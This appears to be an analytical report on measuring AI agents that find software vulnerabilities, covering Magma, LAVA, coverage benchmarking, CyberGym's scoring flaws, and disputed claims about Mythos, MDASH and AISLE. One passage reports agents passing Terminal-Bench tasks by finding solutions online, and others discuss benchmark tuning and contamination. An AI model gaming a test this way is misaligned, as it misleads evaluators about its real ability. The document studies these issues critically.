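Wu and colleagues could tell what their system had missed in Pillow only because people had already found those vulnerabilities. When a tool scans current software, people can check how many of its findings are real, but they can't tell from the findings what it missed. An agent that reports 20 real bugs has done very well if the program contained 22, but badly if it contained 2,000.

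Recall is the share of the bugs present that a tool finds, so calculating it requires ground truth about which bugs are present. Even if most of a tool's reports are real bugs, its recall may be low, because a tool that reports only high-confidence findings will raise few false alarms but may still miss most of the bugs. Judging whether a clean scan means the code is safe therefore requires knowing the tool's recall.

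Nobody has a complete list of the bugs in a large real program, so testers work with partial lists. They either plant bugs themselves or use bugs that people have already found and fixed. Both methods let testers calculate what fraction of the listed bugs an agent finds, but those bugs may not resemble the ones still hidden in current software.

### Putting old bugs back into new code

Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer (2020), in *Magma*, took 118 bugs that developers had already fixed and put them back into recent versions of seven widely used programs and libraries, including the database engine SQLite. For each bug, they read the original report, found the code changes that had fixed it, and worked out which ones to undo. They also wrote down the exact condition under which the bug does harm, and added a small piece of code that checks for it as the program runs. They did this by hand because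 they expected an automated method to produce fewer bugs, and of lower quality. The work takes skill, but two undergraduates with no security background added over 60 bugs in one semester.

The marker records whether a run "reached" the bug and whether the run "triggered" it. Suppose a program divides a total by a count that it reads from a file. Every run that gets to the division reaches the bug, but only a count of zero triggers it. Magma also measures whether the fuzzer detected the bug, since not every memory error causes a crash.

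These distinctions help explain a poor score. A fuzzer that reaches many bugs but triggers few explores the program well without producing the values needed to trigger them. If it triggers many but detects few, it probably needs a better sanitizer. A crash count would be low in both cases, so it couldn't be used to tell these problems apart.

Once a bug has corrupted the program's memory, later markers may record nonsense, so Magma ignores everything after the first triggered bug in a run. The markers also mustn't help the fuzzer find the bug. Many fuzzers target branches of code they haven't tried, and an ordinary "if the count is zero" check would create a branch that leads them to the bug, so Magma records the condition without adding a branch.

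This precaution wouldn't work against an agent that reads source code, because the agent would see the markers. Each one is next to a bug and includes the condition that triggers it. Anyone testing such an agent on Magma would have to remove the markers from the copy the agent reads.

### Do planted bugs predict results on real ones?

Putting old bugs back is slow, so researchers have also written programs that plant artificial bugs automatically. The best-known of these, LAVA, runs a program on an example input and looks for parts of the input that the program hardly uses. It then adds code that corrupts memory if those parts contain a particular number. LAVA can plant hundreds of bugs in one program this way and produce an input that triggers each one.

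In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2021) tested whether success on planted bugs carries over to real ones. They ran eight fuzzers on 20 programs with planted bugs, using more than 80 years of processor time. The fuzzers found 3,421 planted bugs. The same programs also contained at least 50 publicly reported real bugs, and the fuzzers found none of them.

That comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. Most of the real bugs can be detected only with a sanitizer, and the researchers hadn't used one because LAVA's bugs crash the program without it. In the network tool tcpdump, all 17 real bugs they examined required command-line options that the experiment didn't use, so no input could have triggered them.

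The positions of the bugs are better evidence. In the three programs with known real bugs, Bundt and colleagues measured how far each planted bug was from code that fuzzers typically reached within an hour. Of the 204 planted bugs, 172 were at most one jump away. In `file`, a program that identifies file types, two real bugs could be detected without a sanitizer, and to reach either one a fuzzer had to get through at least two functions outside the easily reached code. LAVA plants its bugs along a path that an example input already takes, so they are always close to easily reached code. Real bugs that have survived years of testing tend to be farther from it.

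A technique can also score well on planted bugs because of how the bugs were made. In the 24-hour experiments, the fuzzer AFL found 15 of 861 planted bugs on its own and 655 when given a list of the constants that appear in the program. Such lists are a legitimate and common aid in ordinary fuzzing, but here they contained the exact numbers that trigger LAVA's bugs.

Bundt and colleagues still think planted bugs can show what different fuzzers are good at, as long as nobody assumes they are as hard to find as real ones. Their experiments didn't include language models. An agent might have an extra advantage on planted bugs, because the inserted code can contain variable names that no programmer would choose.

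### Can code coverage stand in for bugs?

Many fuzzing evaluations measure code coverage, which doesn't require known bugs. A fuzzer can't find a bug in code it never runs, so it seems reasonable to prefer a fuzzer that runs more code.

For *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022) ran ten fuzzers on 24 programs, running each fuzzer 20 times for 23 hours on each program. They identified bugs from the 341,595 bug reports these runs produced, rather than starting from a list of known bugs. They grouped the reports automatically into 409 apparent bugs, which two engineers then reduced to 235. No fuzzer found a bug in seven of the 24 programs.

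Coverage and the number of bugs found were strongly correlated, averaging about 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the best fuzzer by coverage was often not the best by bugs found, and the correlation between the two rankings was only about 0.5. When two fuzzers differed significantly on both measures, the one with better coverage usually found fewer bugs on 10 to 20% of the programs.

Both results can be true because the high correlation follows each fuzzer over time, while a ranking compares different fuzzers. Any fuzzer that keeps running will cover more code and find more bugs, but one fuzzer may run a lot of code without supplying the values that make that code fail. In Magma's terms, coverage shows what a fuzzer has reached, not what it has triggered.

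Coverage is even harder to apply to agents, because an agent can read a function without running it, and opening a file doesn't show that the model understood it.

### How CyberGym works

Most published scores for agents on known bugs come from *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects. All of the vulnerabilities came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. For each bug, OSS-Fuzz had kept an input that triggers it and recorded the day the crash stopped. The researchers searched that day's code changes for the fix, then used a language model to turn the developers' note about the fix into a short description of the flaw.

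In the main setting, level 1, the agent receives this description and the source code from before the fix. The description is typically about 24 words long and gives the kind of flaw, its cause and its rough location. The agent must write an input that triggers the flaw. It can test its attempts on the old version of the program, but it never sees the fixed version.

An input passes if it crashes the old version but not the fixed one, with sanitizers on in both. The crash in the old version shows that the input triggers some bug. Running the input on the fixed version checks whether that bug is the one the fix addressed, much as Klees and colleagues used patches to sort crashes by bug.

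The task is demanding. A typical project in the set has about 390,000 lines of code in more than 1,100 files, and Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that human experts need about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from a public report. But the task tests reproduction rather than discovery, because the agent already knows that the flaw exists, what kind it is and where to start looking. Every task also contains a bug, so the agent never has to conclude that the code is sound, and the score doesn't measure false alarms.

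The other levels change how much information the agent receives. At level 0, it gets only the old source code. Level 2 adds the crash's stack trace to the description, and level 3 also adds the patch and the fixed source code. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reproduced 9.4% of the flaws at level 1, with the description, and 3.5% at level 0, without it. Even the level 0 figure isn't a true discovery rate, because an agent that finds a different bug normally fails the task if the fixed version still contains that bug.

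CyberGym also covers only memory errors and similar faults that sanitizers detect, nearly all in C or C++ programs. OSS-Fuzz found every bug in the set, so it contains none that fuzzers overlook. Böhme and colleagues call this survivorship bias. Such a benchmark overrates tools that find the same bugs as earlier tools and gives no credit for finding bugs that those tools missed.

### New bugs found with CyberGym

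Some inputs that failed CyberGym's test still revealed real flaws. During the 2025 evaluation, agents produced 759 inputs that crashed the fixed version of a program as well as the old one. Wang and colleagues tried these on the latest versions, and 35 still caused a crash. After finding the root causes and removing duplicates, they identified nine previously unreported vulnerabilities. They also found 18 cases where the developers' original fix was incomplete.

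The researchers then ran two models on the latest versions of 431 projects without giving the models any descriptions. GPT-4.1 produced 16 crashes, which came from seven new vulnerabilities, and GPT-5 produced 56 crashes, which came from 22. Both models found four of the same vulnerabilities, so together they found 25. The earlier nine bring the total to 34. When the paper was written, developers had patched ten of these, and four had CVE records.

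GPT-5 also did better than GPT-4.1 on CyberGym, and Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the benchmark is a reliable guide to real-world ability. But they compared only two models, and two unrelated measures would rank them in the same order half the time.

### From 18% to above 90%

The scores have risen quickly. The 2025 results in the table come from Wang and colleagues. The security firm depthfirst reports the April 2026 score in an otherwise undated post, *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*. The May score is from Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed*, which introduced MDASH, a system that coordinates more than 100 specialised agents running on several models. Microsoft later reported a higher score in *Beyond the benchmark*. The last row is from Ding and Wu.

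| Date | System | Level 1 score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.9% | All tasks, extended reasoning off |
| 2025 | GPT-5 | 22.0% | Sample of 300 tasks, high reasoning |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 83.1% | |
| May 2026 | MDASH | 88.45% | Several models |
| Later in 2026 | MDASH | 96.5% | Counts any crash, including from the wrong bug |
| November 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 85.3% | One attempt per task |

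Flaws in the benchmark can't explain a rise in scores from about 20% to above 80% in roughly a year, so agents have become far better at this task. Small differences between top scores may reflect test conditions, which vary widely. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a report on training models for security work, compares closed and open models on CyberGym. It takes the closed models' scores from their developers but runs all the open models in the same setup. The leaderboard on CyberGym's website counts a task as solved if any trial succeeds, which favours agents given more attempts.

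depthfirst writes that several companies now claim more than 90%, and that the gap between 90% and 95% may owe more to tuning for the benchmark than to better security work. The firm sells security tools and was preparing to publish its own evaluation methods, but its complaint about mismatched descriptions, patches and crashes turned out to be right.

### The November 2026 audit

A pass under CyberGym's rule shows that the old and fixed versions behave differently on the agent's input, but not why. Ding and Wu therefore checked whether the materials for each task are consistent. They separately checked whether the inputs from one complete run triggered the intended bug, which they defined as the bug that caused the crash in the task's crash report.

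They judged 338 tasks (22.4%) to have inconsistent materials. In 205 of these, the fixed version still contains a bug that fits the description, usually because developers had repaired only part of the flaw. An agent may trigger the right bug in such a task and still fail, because its input crashes the fixed version too. In another 110 tasks, the description and the patch concern the same bug, but the crash report concerns a different one. An agent that follows the description will look for the wrong bug. Fourteen more tasks have a misleading description. The last nine have an unrelated patch, which makes no difference at level 1 because neither the agent nor the scoring uses it.

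The run Ding and Wu examined used GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, with one attempt at each task, a four-hour limit and no web search. It passed 1,286 of the 1,507 tasks, or 85.3%. They judged that 1,187 of the passing inputs triggered the intended bug and 89 triggered a different one. For the other ten, there wasn't enough evidence to tell. If a pass requires the intended bug, the score falls to 78.8%.

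One of the 89 involves HarfBuzz, a library that arranges text for display. The agent was asked to reproduce a bug in the code that reads one kind of table in font files. Its input contained no such table and crashed the program through a different, real bug elsewhere in the font-reading code. The input passed because the fixed version also included an unrelated repair for that second bug.

The figures from this run can produce four quite different scores:

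| What counts as a success | Tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Any crash of the old version | 1,435 | 95.2% |
| Crash of the old version but not the fixed one (CyberGym's rule) | 1,286 | 85.3% |
| The intended bug, even if the fixed version also crashes | 1,207 | 80.1% |
| The intended bug, and no crash of the fixed version | 1,187 | 78.8% |

The third row includes 20 inputs that CyberGym rejected even though they seem to have triggered the right bug. The benchmark therefore makes errors in both directions, but wrong passes were much more common than wrong failures in this run.

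CyberGym claims to measure whether agents can reproduce specific vulnerabilities, so the stricter rule makes more sense. A maintainer who needs a demonstration of one particular bug isn't helped by a demonstration of another. Still, 78.8% is not obviously the fairest score, because the agent sees only the description, and an agent that triggers a bug fitting the description has done what it was told. The HarfBuzz input would deserve some credit in a test of whether agents can break real programs.

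Correcting the faulty tasks wouldn't remove the problem entirely. Even among tasks with no inconsistency, 39 of 1,052 passing inputs (3.7%) triggered a different bug, because the fixed version can contain several repairs. In the 110 tasks whose description and patch both concern another bug, 28 of 70 passing inputs (40%) did.

The audit also has weaknesses, which Ding and Wu acknowledge. A language model did much of the judging. It labelled every task twice, and the two rounds agreed on 1,400 tasks, leaving 107 for experts to settle. Reviewers then rechecked 90 of the 1,400 without seeing the labels and overturned two. Only 40 of those 90 came from the 1,134 tasks that both rounds had found consistent. The reviewers found no errors among the 40, but that result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 7.5%, or about 85 more faulty tasks.

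There are other reasons to doubt the 78.8%. Ding and Wu accepted 782 of the passing inputs because the type of crash and the top three functions on the stack matched the original crash report, but different bugs can match on both. The language model judged nearly all the remaining crashes, and nobody has independently checked either group. The results also come from one run of one model. A recheck could raise or lower the score, but the HarfBuzz case shows that the rule can accept the wrong bug.

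The change in scoring lowered GLM-5.3's result by 6.6 percentage points, more than the 5.35-point gap between Mythos Preview and MDASH in spring 2026. Other systems may have gained more or less than GLM-5.3 from passes for triggering the wrong bug, so a 5.35-point lead doesn't establish which system is better at reproducing bugs.

### Microsoft's tests of MDASH

When Microsoft announced MDASH, it reported new findings in Windows and the results of three smaller tests. The first test used StorageDrive, a sample device driver that Microsoft uses in job interviews with security researchers. It contains 21 planted vulnerabilities, and MDASH found all of them in one run with no false alarms. For the other two tests, Microsoft ran MDASH on old versions of clfs.sys, the Windows component that manages log files, and tcpip.sys, which handles network traffic. It then counted how many of the confirmed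 vulnerabilities from the past five years MDASH found in each.

| Test | Bugs found | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs in StorageDrive | 21 of 21 | 85–100% |
| Past vulnerabilities in clfs.sys | 27 of 28 | 82–99% |
| Past vulnerabilities in tcpip.sys | 7 of 7 | 65–100% |

(Microsoft gives the middle result as 96% of 28 cases, which must mean 27.)

All three results are very good, but the sets are small. A system that found only two-thirds of such bugs would find all seven bugs in a set of seven about 6% of the time. The intervals account only for chance, and they are valid only if the bugs are a fair sample of the ones that matter.

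The planted bugs probably aren't a fair sample of real bugs, because interview candidates must be able to find at least some of them in limited time, and people who plant bugs tend to choose recognisable mistakes. Microsoft suggests the test shows MDASH approaching the ability of professional researchers, but that is a lot to conclude from one exercise. One advantage of the test is that Microsoft has never published the driver, so the models are unlikely to have read it during training.

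The historical cases are real bugs in code that experts had reviewed heavily, so they are better evidence that MDASH can find difficult bugs, but weaker evidence that it can find unfamiliar ones. Microsoft built its specialised agents by studying past CVE records and their patches. If that material included any of the 35 cases in the two tests, the agents had some help finding them. Microsoft also partly credits the clfs.sys result to a plugin its engineers wrote for that component, which constructs the log files needed to demonstrate a bug. That result therefore applies to MDASH with the plugin.

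These two results also lack a count of false alarms. A tool that flagged every function in tcpip.sys would find all seven bugs but be useless. MDASH presumably does much better than that, because it has agents that argue against each finding. Microsoft itself warns that the historical results don't predict how many of the next bugs in clfs.sys the system will find.

Microsoft labels MDASH's later CyberGym score of 96.5% "any crash" and explains that it includes vulnerabilities other than the intended one. If that means any crash of the old version counts, the closest comparison is GLM-5.3's 95.2%, not its 85.3%. If MDASH's earlier score of 88.45% followed CyberGym's normal rule, some of the improvement may come from the change in scoring.

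Microsoft's account of the 52 tasks that MDASH failed is more informative than the score. In eight, the system never identified the intended bug. In ten, it found the bug, but the agents that check findings rejected it as a false alarm. In the remaining 34, it couldn't produce a working input. The ten rejected findings show that strict filtering discards some real bugs along with the false alarms.

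Microsoft then tried newer models on those 52 failures, and three configurations solved 19, 21 and 23 of them. It projects scores of 97.8 to 98.1%, assuming the newer models would still solve everything the old ones had. Retrying only the failures can't lower a score, and the original models might have solved some of them on a second attempt. To find out how much the newer models helped, Microsoft would have to run them on all 1,507 tasks.

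### Remembered answers and shortcuts

CyberGym's bugs and their fixes are public, so a model's training data may include them. In 2025, Wang and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing each model's success on bugs disclosed before and after its training data ended. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 11.9% of the older bugs and 12.5% of the newer ones, while GPT-4.1 reproduced 9.7% of the older bugs and 5.6% of the newer ones. The difference was not statistically significant for any of the four models they tested.

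But each group of newer bugs contained only 88 to 142 bugs, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. GPT-4.1 solved eight of its 142 newer tasks, which is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 11%. The test also can't be repeated on recent models with the same tasks, because the newest bug in CyberGym dates from April 2025 and models released in 2026 have probably trained on later data.

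Wang and colleagues also argue that memory wouldn't help much, because reproducing a flaw takes a chain of reasoning that nobody has published. That is probably true of most tasks, but some answers may be public. OSS-Fuzz projects come with example inputs, which Microsoft chose not to use in its CyberGym runs because some might already trigger the bugs.

An agent with internet access can look up an answer instead of remembering it. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* reports that agents passed some tasks in that benchmark, which tests command-line work, by finding the solutions online. The organisers now score such attempts as zero and require a full record of every successful attempt, so that others can see how the agent did it. Ding and Wu switched off web search in their CyberGym run and hid the fixed versions from the agent.

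A team can also tune its system to a benchmark without seeing the answers. If developers test each change on the same tasks and keep whatever raises the score, some of those changes will suit only those tasks. Microsoft used CyberGym results to guide how it rebuilt MDASH, then reported the new version's score on the same benchmark. *Feyospace-v1* describes a subset of 200 CyberGym tasks for testing during development, and its final comparison uses all 1,507 tasks, including those 200. Böhme and colleagues recommend developing a tool on one set of programs and evaluating it on another.

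Private code avoids most of these problems, but outsiders can't check the results. Recent bugs also work, but only until the next models have trained on them. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a newer benchmark from the same group as CyberGym, requires agents to find vulnerabilities and repair them. According to depthfirst, it has 920 tasks from 139 projects. It comes much closer to a test of discovery, although its tasks are public too.

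## Does the agent do better than other tools, and what did people contribute?

Benchmarks such as CyberGym at least give every agent the same tasks, but most claims that one tool beats another come from searches of current software. These searches often took place months apart, on different versions of the code and with very different spending. A fair comparison gives each tool the same code version, budget and starting information, and counts results by the same rules.

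Scoring or running tools differently can distort a ranking. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* puts Mythos 15th out of 17 for recall on one kind of access-control flaw. But Semgrep judged Mythos's reports with a language model and the others' with a fixed matching procedure. It also ran Mythos inside a product that looks for many kinds of flaw at once. Semgrep discloses both differences, so readers can give the ranking less weight.

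Which model does better can also depend on the budget. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay that weighs the sceptics' arguments, describes a test by the security firm XBOW in which Mythos was much better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at finding flaws from source code. XBOW still thought GPT-5.5 was probably the better choice for most uses, because it costs far less to run. Mythos does better when each model gets the same number of runs, but it might not if each gets the same amount of money. A reader comments that some outside tests used a weaker pre-release version of Mythos Preview, so two results under the same model name may not be comparable.

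### Tools that run later search cleaner code

Before anyone ran Mythos on curl, the project had used AI tools from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI. Stenberg estimates that these led to 200 to 300 bug fixes over eight to ten months, and probably a dozen or more CVE records. Mythos then found one accepted vulnerability and about twenty other bugs. Stenberg called this smaller total "only natural", because there were more bugs left to find when the earlier tools ran, and they were easier to find.

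The order in which tools run can greatly affect how many bugs each one finds. Suppose a program has 50 easy bugs and 50 hard ones, and two equally good tools each have a 90% chance of finding any easy bug and a 10% chance of finding any hard one. The first tool to run finds about 50 bugs (45 easy and 5 hard), and the maintainers fix them. That leaves 5 easy bugs and 45 hard ones, of which the second tool finds about nine. Anyone who compared only the totals would think the first tool was more than five times as good as the second.

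Walker (2026), in *ZeroPath Outperforms Mythos In Real World Test*, makes this mistake by comparing nearly 170 fixes from late 2025 with the single low-severity flaw from Mythos. The comparison also counts every kind of fix for ZeroPath but only the accepted vulnerability for Mythos. ZeroPath didn't find all of the roughly 170 issues either, since Joshua Rogers, who reported them, had also used other AI scanners.

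A tool that runs after another and still finds more flaws has a much better case for being the stronger tool. AISLE received credit for 6 of the 18 CVE records in curl's June release, all 6 for flaws still in the code after the Mythos scan (AISLE, 2026). A critic objected in the comments on the Mythos essay that AISLE had been scanning curl for months, while Mythos got one attempt. Stanislav Fort, AISLE's founder and chief scientist, replied that AISLE had also had "one shot" at the repaired code, and that one shot meant many parallel analyses for both systems. If so, the number of scans tells readers very little about the budget, and neither side gave the number of analyses or their cost.

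The same thing happened more dramatically in August. On the 24th, Stenberg posted that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. AISLE then sent a batch of reports, and six of its findings became CVE records, all of low severity. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) calls the result "six to zero". Stenberg had posted the other tools' results before AISLE sent its reports, and curl's maintainers decided which reports counted, so this is good evidence that AISLE's system could find flaws that the other two had missed.

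The comparison is weaker evidence about which system is better overall. Mythos had already reported its earlier findings, so its zero covers only what it could add to them. Fort doesn't say which models AISLE used, how much it spent or how much work people did. The figures also aren't quite consistent. Fort says the six were among 29 reports that Stenberg counted the next day, but dates three of the six to 26 and 27 August, apparently after that count.

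Anthropic's models had not reached their limit either. Within weeks, Luna Tong of Anthropic had found the high-severity flaw in curl, and in November OSS Scanner found five more vulnerabilities. Stenberg notes that Anthropic doesn't seem to say which model the service uses. The zero result in August therefore applies only to one set-up at one time.

### The small-model test of April 2026

The best-known dispute over a comparison began within days of the Mythos announcement. AISLE took the flaws that Anthropic had showcased, isolated the relevant code and gave it to models that anyone could use. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort argued that small, cheap models could do much of the same analysis as Mythos, and that a security firm's real advantage is "the system, not the model".

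For the flaw in FreeBSD's file server, each model received the faulty function and some background, including that a key value came from the network. The models had no tools, and each answered in a single reply. All eight found the flaw. The smallest used 3.6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens (word fragments).

The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was much harder. It depends on what happens when very large numbers wrap around to small ones, and AISLE prompted the models to consider this. Even so, by AISLE's own grading, only GPT-OSS-120b, an open model from OpenAI, produced the full explanation, while Kimi K2 produced part of it. Qwen3 32B, which had done well on the FreeBSD flaw, described the code as robust.

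Fort also reports that small models often beat large ones on a short Java program that looks vulnerable but isn't. This evidence is weak because it comes from one public exercise, which Fort thinks was almost certainly in the models' training data. The post is also inconsistent. According to its text, every Anthropic model up to Opus 4.5 failed, but three of them are listed as partly or borderline correct in its table.

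After publication, a reader named Chase Brower gave one of the models the repaired FreeBSD function, and it still reported a vulnerability. AISLE then ran six models three times each on both the vulnerable and repaired versions. They flagged the vulnerable code in all 18 runs but also flagged the repaired code in 12 of 18. Only some runs were recorded for a seventh model, Gemma 4 31B, and including it makes the second figure 13 of 19. Fort published these results as an update and called the test very fair.

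Three of the six models flagged both the vulnerable and the repaired version of the function in every run, so their warnings couldn't show whether the function was safe. Taking a majority vote over more runs wouldn't help, because they made the same mistake every time. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right in all six runs, though three runs on the repaired code are too few to show that its false alarm rate is low.

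False alarms matter a lot because most code is sound. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed, and a model flags all ten. The table shows how many of the 9,990 sound functions it would also flag.

| False alarm rate | False alarms | Share of warnings that are real |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 6,660 | 0.15% |
| 10% | 999 | 1% |
| 1% | about 100 | 9% |
| 0.1% | about 10 | 50% |

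At the two-thirds rate, a reviewer would have to read about 667 false alarms for each real flaw. That rate is probably too high for ordinary code, because the repaired function still handles untrusted data and looks a lot like the vulnerable one. A function that adds two numbers should be easier to recognize as safe. But even a model that wrongly flagged one safe function in a hundred would produce ten false alarms for each real flaw.

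Fort acknowledges that the test gives an upper bound on how well the models would do when searching a full codebase. He also argues that the false alarms support his main point, since a good system around the model would remove them. That is a reasonable argument for building such a system, but the April test didn't include one.

### How much of the work is picking out the code?

The main objection was that AISLE had done the hardest part before the models began. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested this by giving five models the same two flaws, with the whole file in one experiment and only the faulty function in the other. Each model had eight tries at each task.

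The table gives the results for the three flagship models. An answer counts here if its main finding was the right flaw and it explained enough of the cause. For OpenBSD, that meant explaining at least two of three parts, and for FreeBSD, one specific weakness in the size calculation.

| Model | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function only | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
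| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

(Opus did mention the right FreeBSD function in seven of its whole-file tries, but only after naming a different bug first. Gemini recognised the general nature of the FreeBSD flaw when it saw the function alone.)

So the critics were right that picking out the code is a large part of the work, but both sides overstated their results. Semgrep's summary says that none of the models found the flaws without "extremely revealing hints", although two of them did well once they had the right function. The essay on Mythos goes further, saying the models "still mostly failed" even with the right function, which seems to conflict with Semgrep's tables.

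Semgrep's test also can't show how far ahead Mythos is, because nobody ran Mythos under the same conditions. Carlini and colleagues found the OpenBSD flaw in a search of about a thousand runs and don't say how many of those runs examined the right file. Opus missed it all eight times, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to 32%. At close to that rate, a longer search would very likely have found the flaw.

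Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* changed the scaffold instead. The model under test first divided the file into chunks, then separate agents examined one chunk each and could look up other files. Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three of Vidoc's runs, while the same model missed it in all eight of Semgrep's. If the two set-ups were equally good, the chance that all three successes would be Vidoc's is 1 in 165. The prompts and graders also differed, so chunking may not explain the whole gap, but something in the set-up made a large difference.

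Even with the scaffold, GPT-5.4 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all three of Vidoc's runs. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw and one in Botan, a cryptography library, every time. Neither fully reproduced the flaws in the video software FFmpeg or the encryption library wolfSSL. Model and scaffold evidently depend on each other, so crediting either with a fixed share of the result would be a mistake.

People still chose the file in Vidoc's experiment, and Vidoc, which sells security tools, published no count of false alarms. It reports that scanning one file cost less than $30. The FreeBSD kernel has roughly 35,000 files, so a search that didn't start with the right one could cost up to about $1 million. (Most files would presumably cost much less than the maximum, and a sensible scaffold would skip many of them.)

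### AISLE's test of a whole scanner

AISLE's next experiment addressed the objection more directly. Fort's *System Over Model* describes nano-analyzer, a simple program that sends every file in a project to a cheap model. The model first writes a short briefing on the file, then uses it to look for flaws. In further calls, the model challenges each finding, searches the rest of the code for evidence and decides whether to keep the finding. Nano-analyzer never runs the code it scans.

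AISLE tested it on the full 1,653-line file that contained the FreeBSD flaw, before and after the repair. Six models were run three times each on both versions. Three of the six were also in the earlier repaired-code test, so the table shows their results separately.

| Test | Reported the flaw in vulnerable code | Reported it in repaired code |
|---|---|---|
| Single function, all six models | 18 of 18 | 12 of 18 |
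| Whole scanner, all six models | 13 of 18 | 1 of 18 |
| Single function, the three models in both tests | 9 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Whole scanner, the three models in both tests | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

Much of the fall from 12 false alarms to one comes from the change of models, not from the scanner. Three models that had produced eight of the 12 false alarms were replaced in the second test by models that produced none. The three models used in both tests went from four false alarms to one, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 29% of the time.

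The tests also appear to measure different things. In the whole-file test, Fort scored a run on the repaired code as correct if it produced no finding related to the known flaw, so a run could pass even if it reported other problems that didn't exist. That means 1 in 18 is not a false alarm rate for the file, and it can't be used in the calculation with 10,000 functions.

AISLE then scanned the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 7.5 million lines, in ten hours. Hundreds of findings survived the scanner's own checks. The team ranked them by the scanner's confidence, reviewed the top 30 to 40 with coding assistants, and found that some were real. The maintainer of FreeBSD's file server confirmed one bug and prepared to commit the fix, although the post's heading refers to two confirmed bugs. AISLE also reported what it describes as a 26-year-old memory error, which FreeBSD's security team was still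 investigating.

This answers much of the criticism. A cheap model can find at least one of Anthropic's showcased flaws without a person extracting the function first, and can find new bugs in a large, well-maintained system. AISLE spent less than $100 in model fees on all the scans and tests for the post.

However, Fort doesn't report how many of the hundreds of findings were false, or where the showcased flaw would have ranked among them. If it had ranked 200th and people had read only the first 40, they would have missed it. The coding assistants that helped with the review may also have used much stronger models than the scanner, and the $100 may not include their cost. The post gives no result for the harder OpenBSD flaw, on which most small models had failed. When AISLE tried the scanner on its own earlier discoveries in the encryption library OpenSSL, the scanner reliably detected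 only a handful, and Fort expects it to miss most of the complex ones.

### Anthropic's comparison and "missed by every fuzzer"

Anthropic compared its models on about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz. This test controls for more differences than the other comparisons, since each model had one run at the same entry points. It graded crashes on five levels, from a simple crash to full control of the program. The result at the top level is convincing because Mythos Preview reached it on ten fully patched targets, while Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each reached the third level once and never went higher.

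The size of the gap at the two lowest levels is less certain. Mythos Preview's 595 crashes there were roughly two to four times as many as Opus's, depending on whether Opus's 100 or so at the second level are included in its 150 to 175 at the first. Carlini and colleagues don't give the cost per run, so part of this lead might disappear if both models were run on the same budget and Opus got more attempts. Extra attempts seem much less likely to close the gap at the fifth level.

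The comparison includes no fuzzer, so it can't show that an agent is better than one. The claim that agents are better than fuzzers is based on individual discoveries. Carlini and colleagues write that a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg had been "missed by every fuzzer and human" who reviewed the code, and they take this as a sign of a qualitative difference.

The FFmpeg flaw appears only when a single video frame consists of an extraordinary number of separate pieces. Random changes to ordinary video files would hardly ever produce such a frame, but someone reading the code can notice that a counter may outgrow the space reserved for it. People have fuzzed FFmpeg heavily for years, so the bug's survival is good evidence that fuzzing, as people practise it, is poor at finding such flaws.

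Maintainers have already fixed the bugs that fuzzers found, so nearly every bug left in a well-fuzzed program is one that fuzzers missed. Any tool that works differently will look good on what remains, just as a fuzzer might look good on code already cleared of the bugs that agents find. Finding bugs that fuzzers missed therefore doesn't show that the agent is the better tool overall. Nobody knows how many of the fuzzers' earlier finds the agent would have missed.

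A long history of fuzzing also doesn't prove that a fuzzer could have found a particular bug. The fuzzer may never have used the necessary settings, as Bundt and colleagues found with tcpdump, or may have started from unsuitable seeds. A fairer test would give an agent and several current fuzzers the same budget to search an old version of a program, from before the bugs found by fuzzing were fixed, and count the root causes that each finds. Carlini and colleagues spent about $10,000 on several hundred runs over FFmpeg, which would buy a great deal of processor time for a fuzzer.

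### Model, scaffold and people

"An AI found it" can describe very different divisions of labour. In every case in the table, people chose the target and designed the scaffold or the prompts. The cases differ in who narrowed the search and who filtered the results.

| Work | Who or what narrowed the search | Who or what filtered the output |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's search of OpenBSD and FFmpeg | The model ranked files by how promising they looked | Another run of the model, then hired experts for the most severe findings |
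| AISLE's single-function test | People cut out the function and added hints | No filter |
| AISLE's scan of the FreeBSD kernel | Almost nothing, since the scanner read nearly every source file | The small model, then people with coding assistants |
| Vidoc's reproductions | People chose the file, and the model divided it into chunks | People compared the results with the known flaw |

Carlini and colleagues write that Mythos Preview found almost all of its vulnerabilities with no human intervention after the initial prompt, and the model wrote the bug reports too. Nothing in the published method contradicts this strong claim about discovery. The claim doesn't cover the choice of projects beforehand or the experts' checks afterwards, both of which benefit a maintainer who receives a clean, accurate report.

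The Mythos scan of curl involved more human direction. The report describes its method as "hand-driven analysis" that used several agents to read files in parallel. Stenberg chose not to name the person who ran the scan. The disappointing result therefore reflects that person's choices as well as the model's ability, and someone else might have got better results with the same model.

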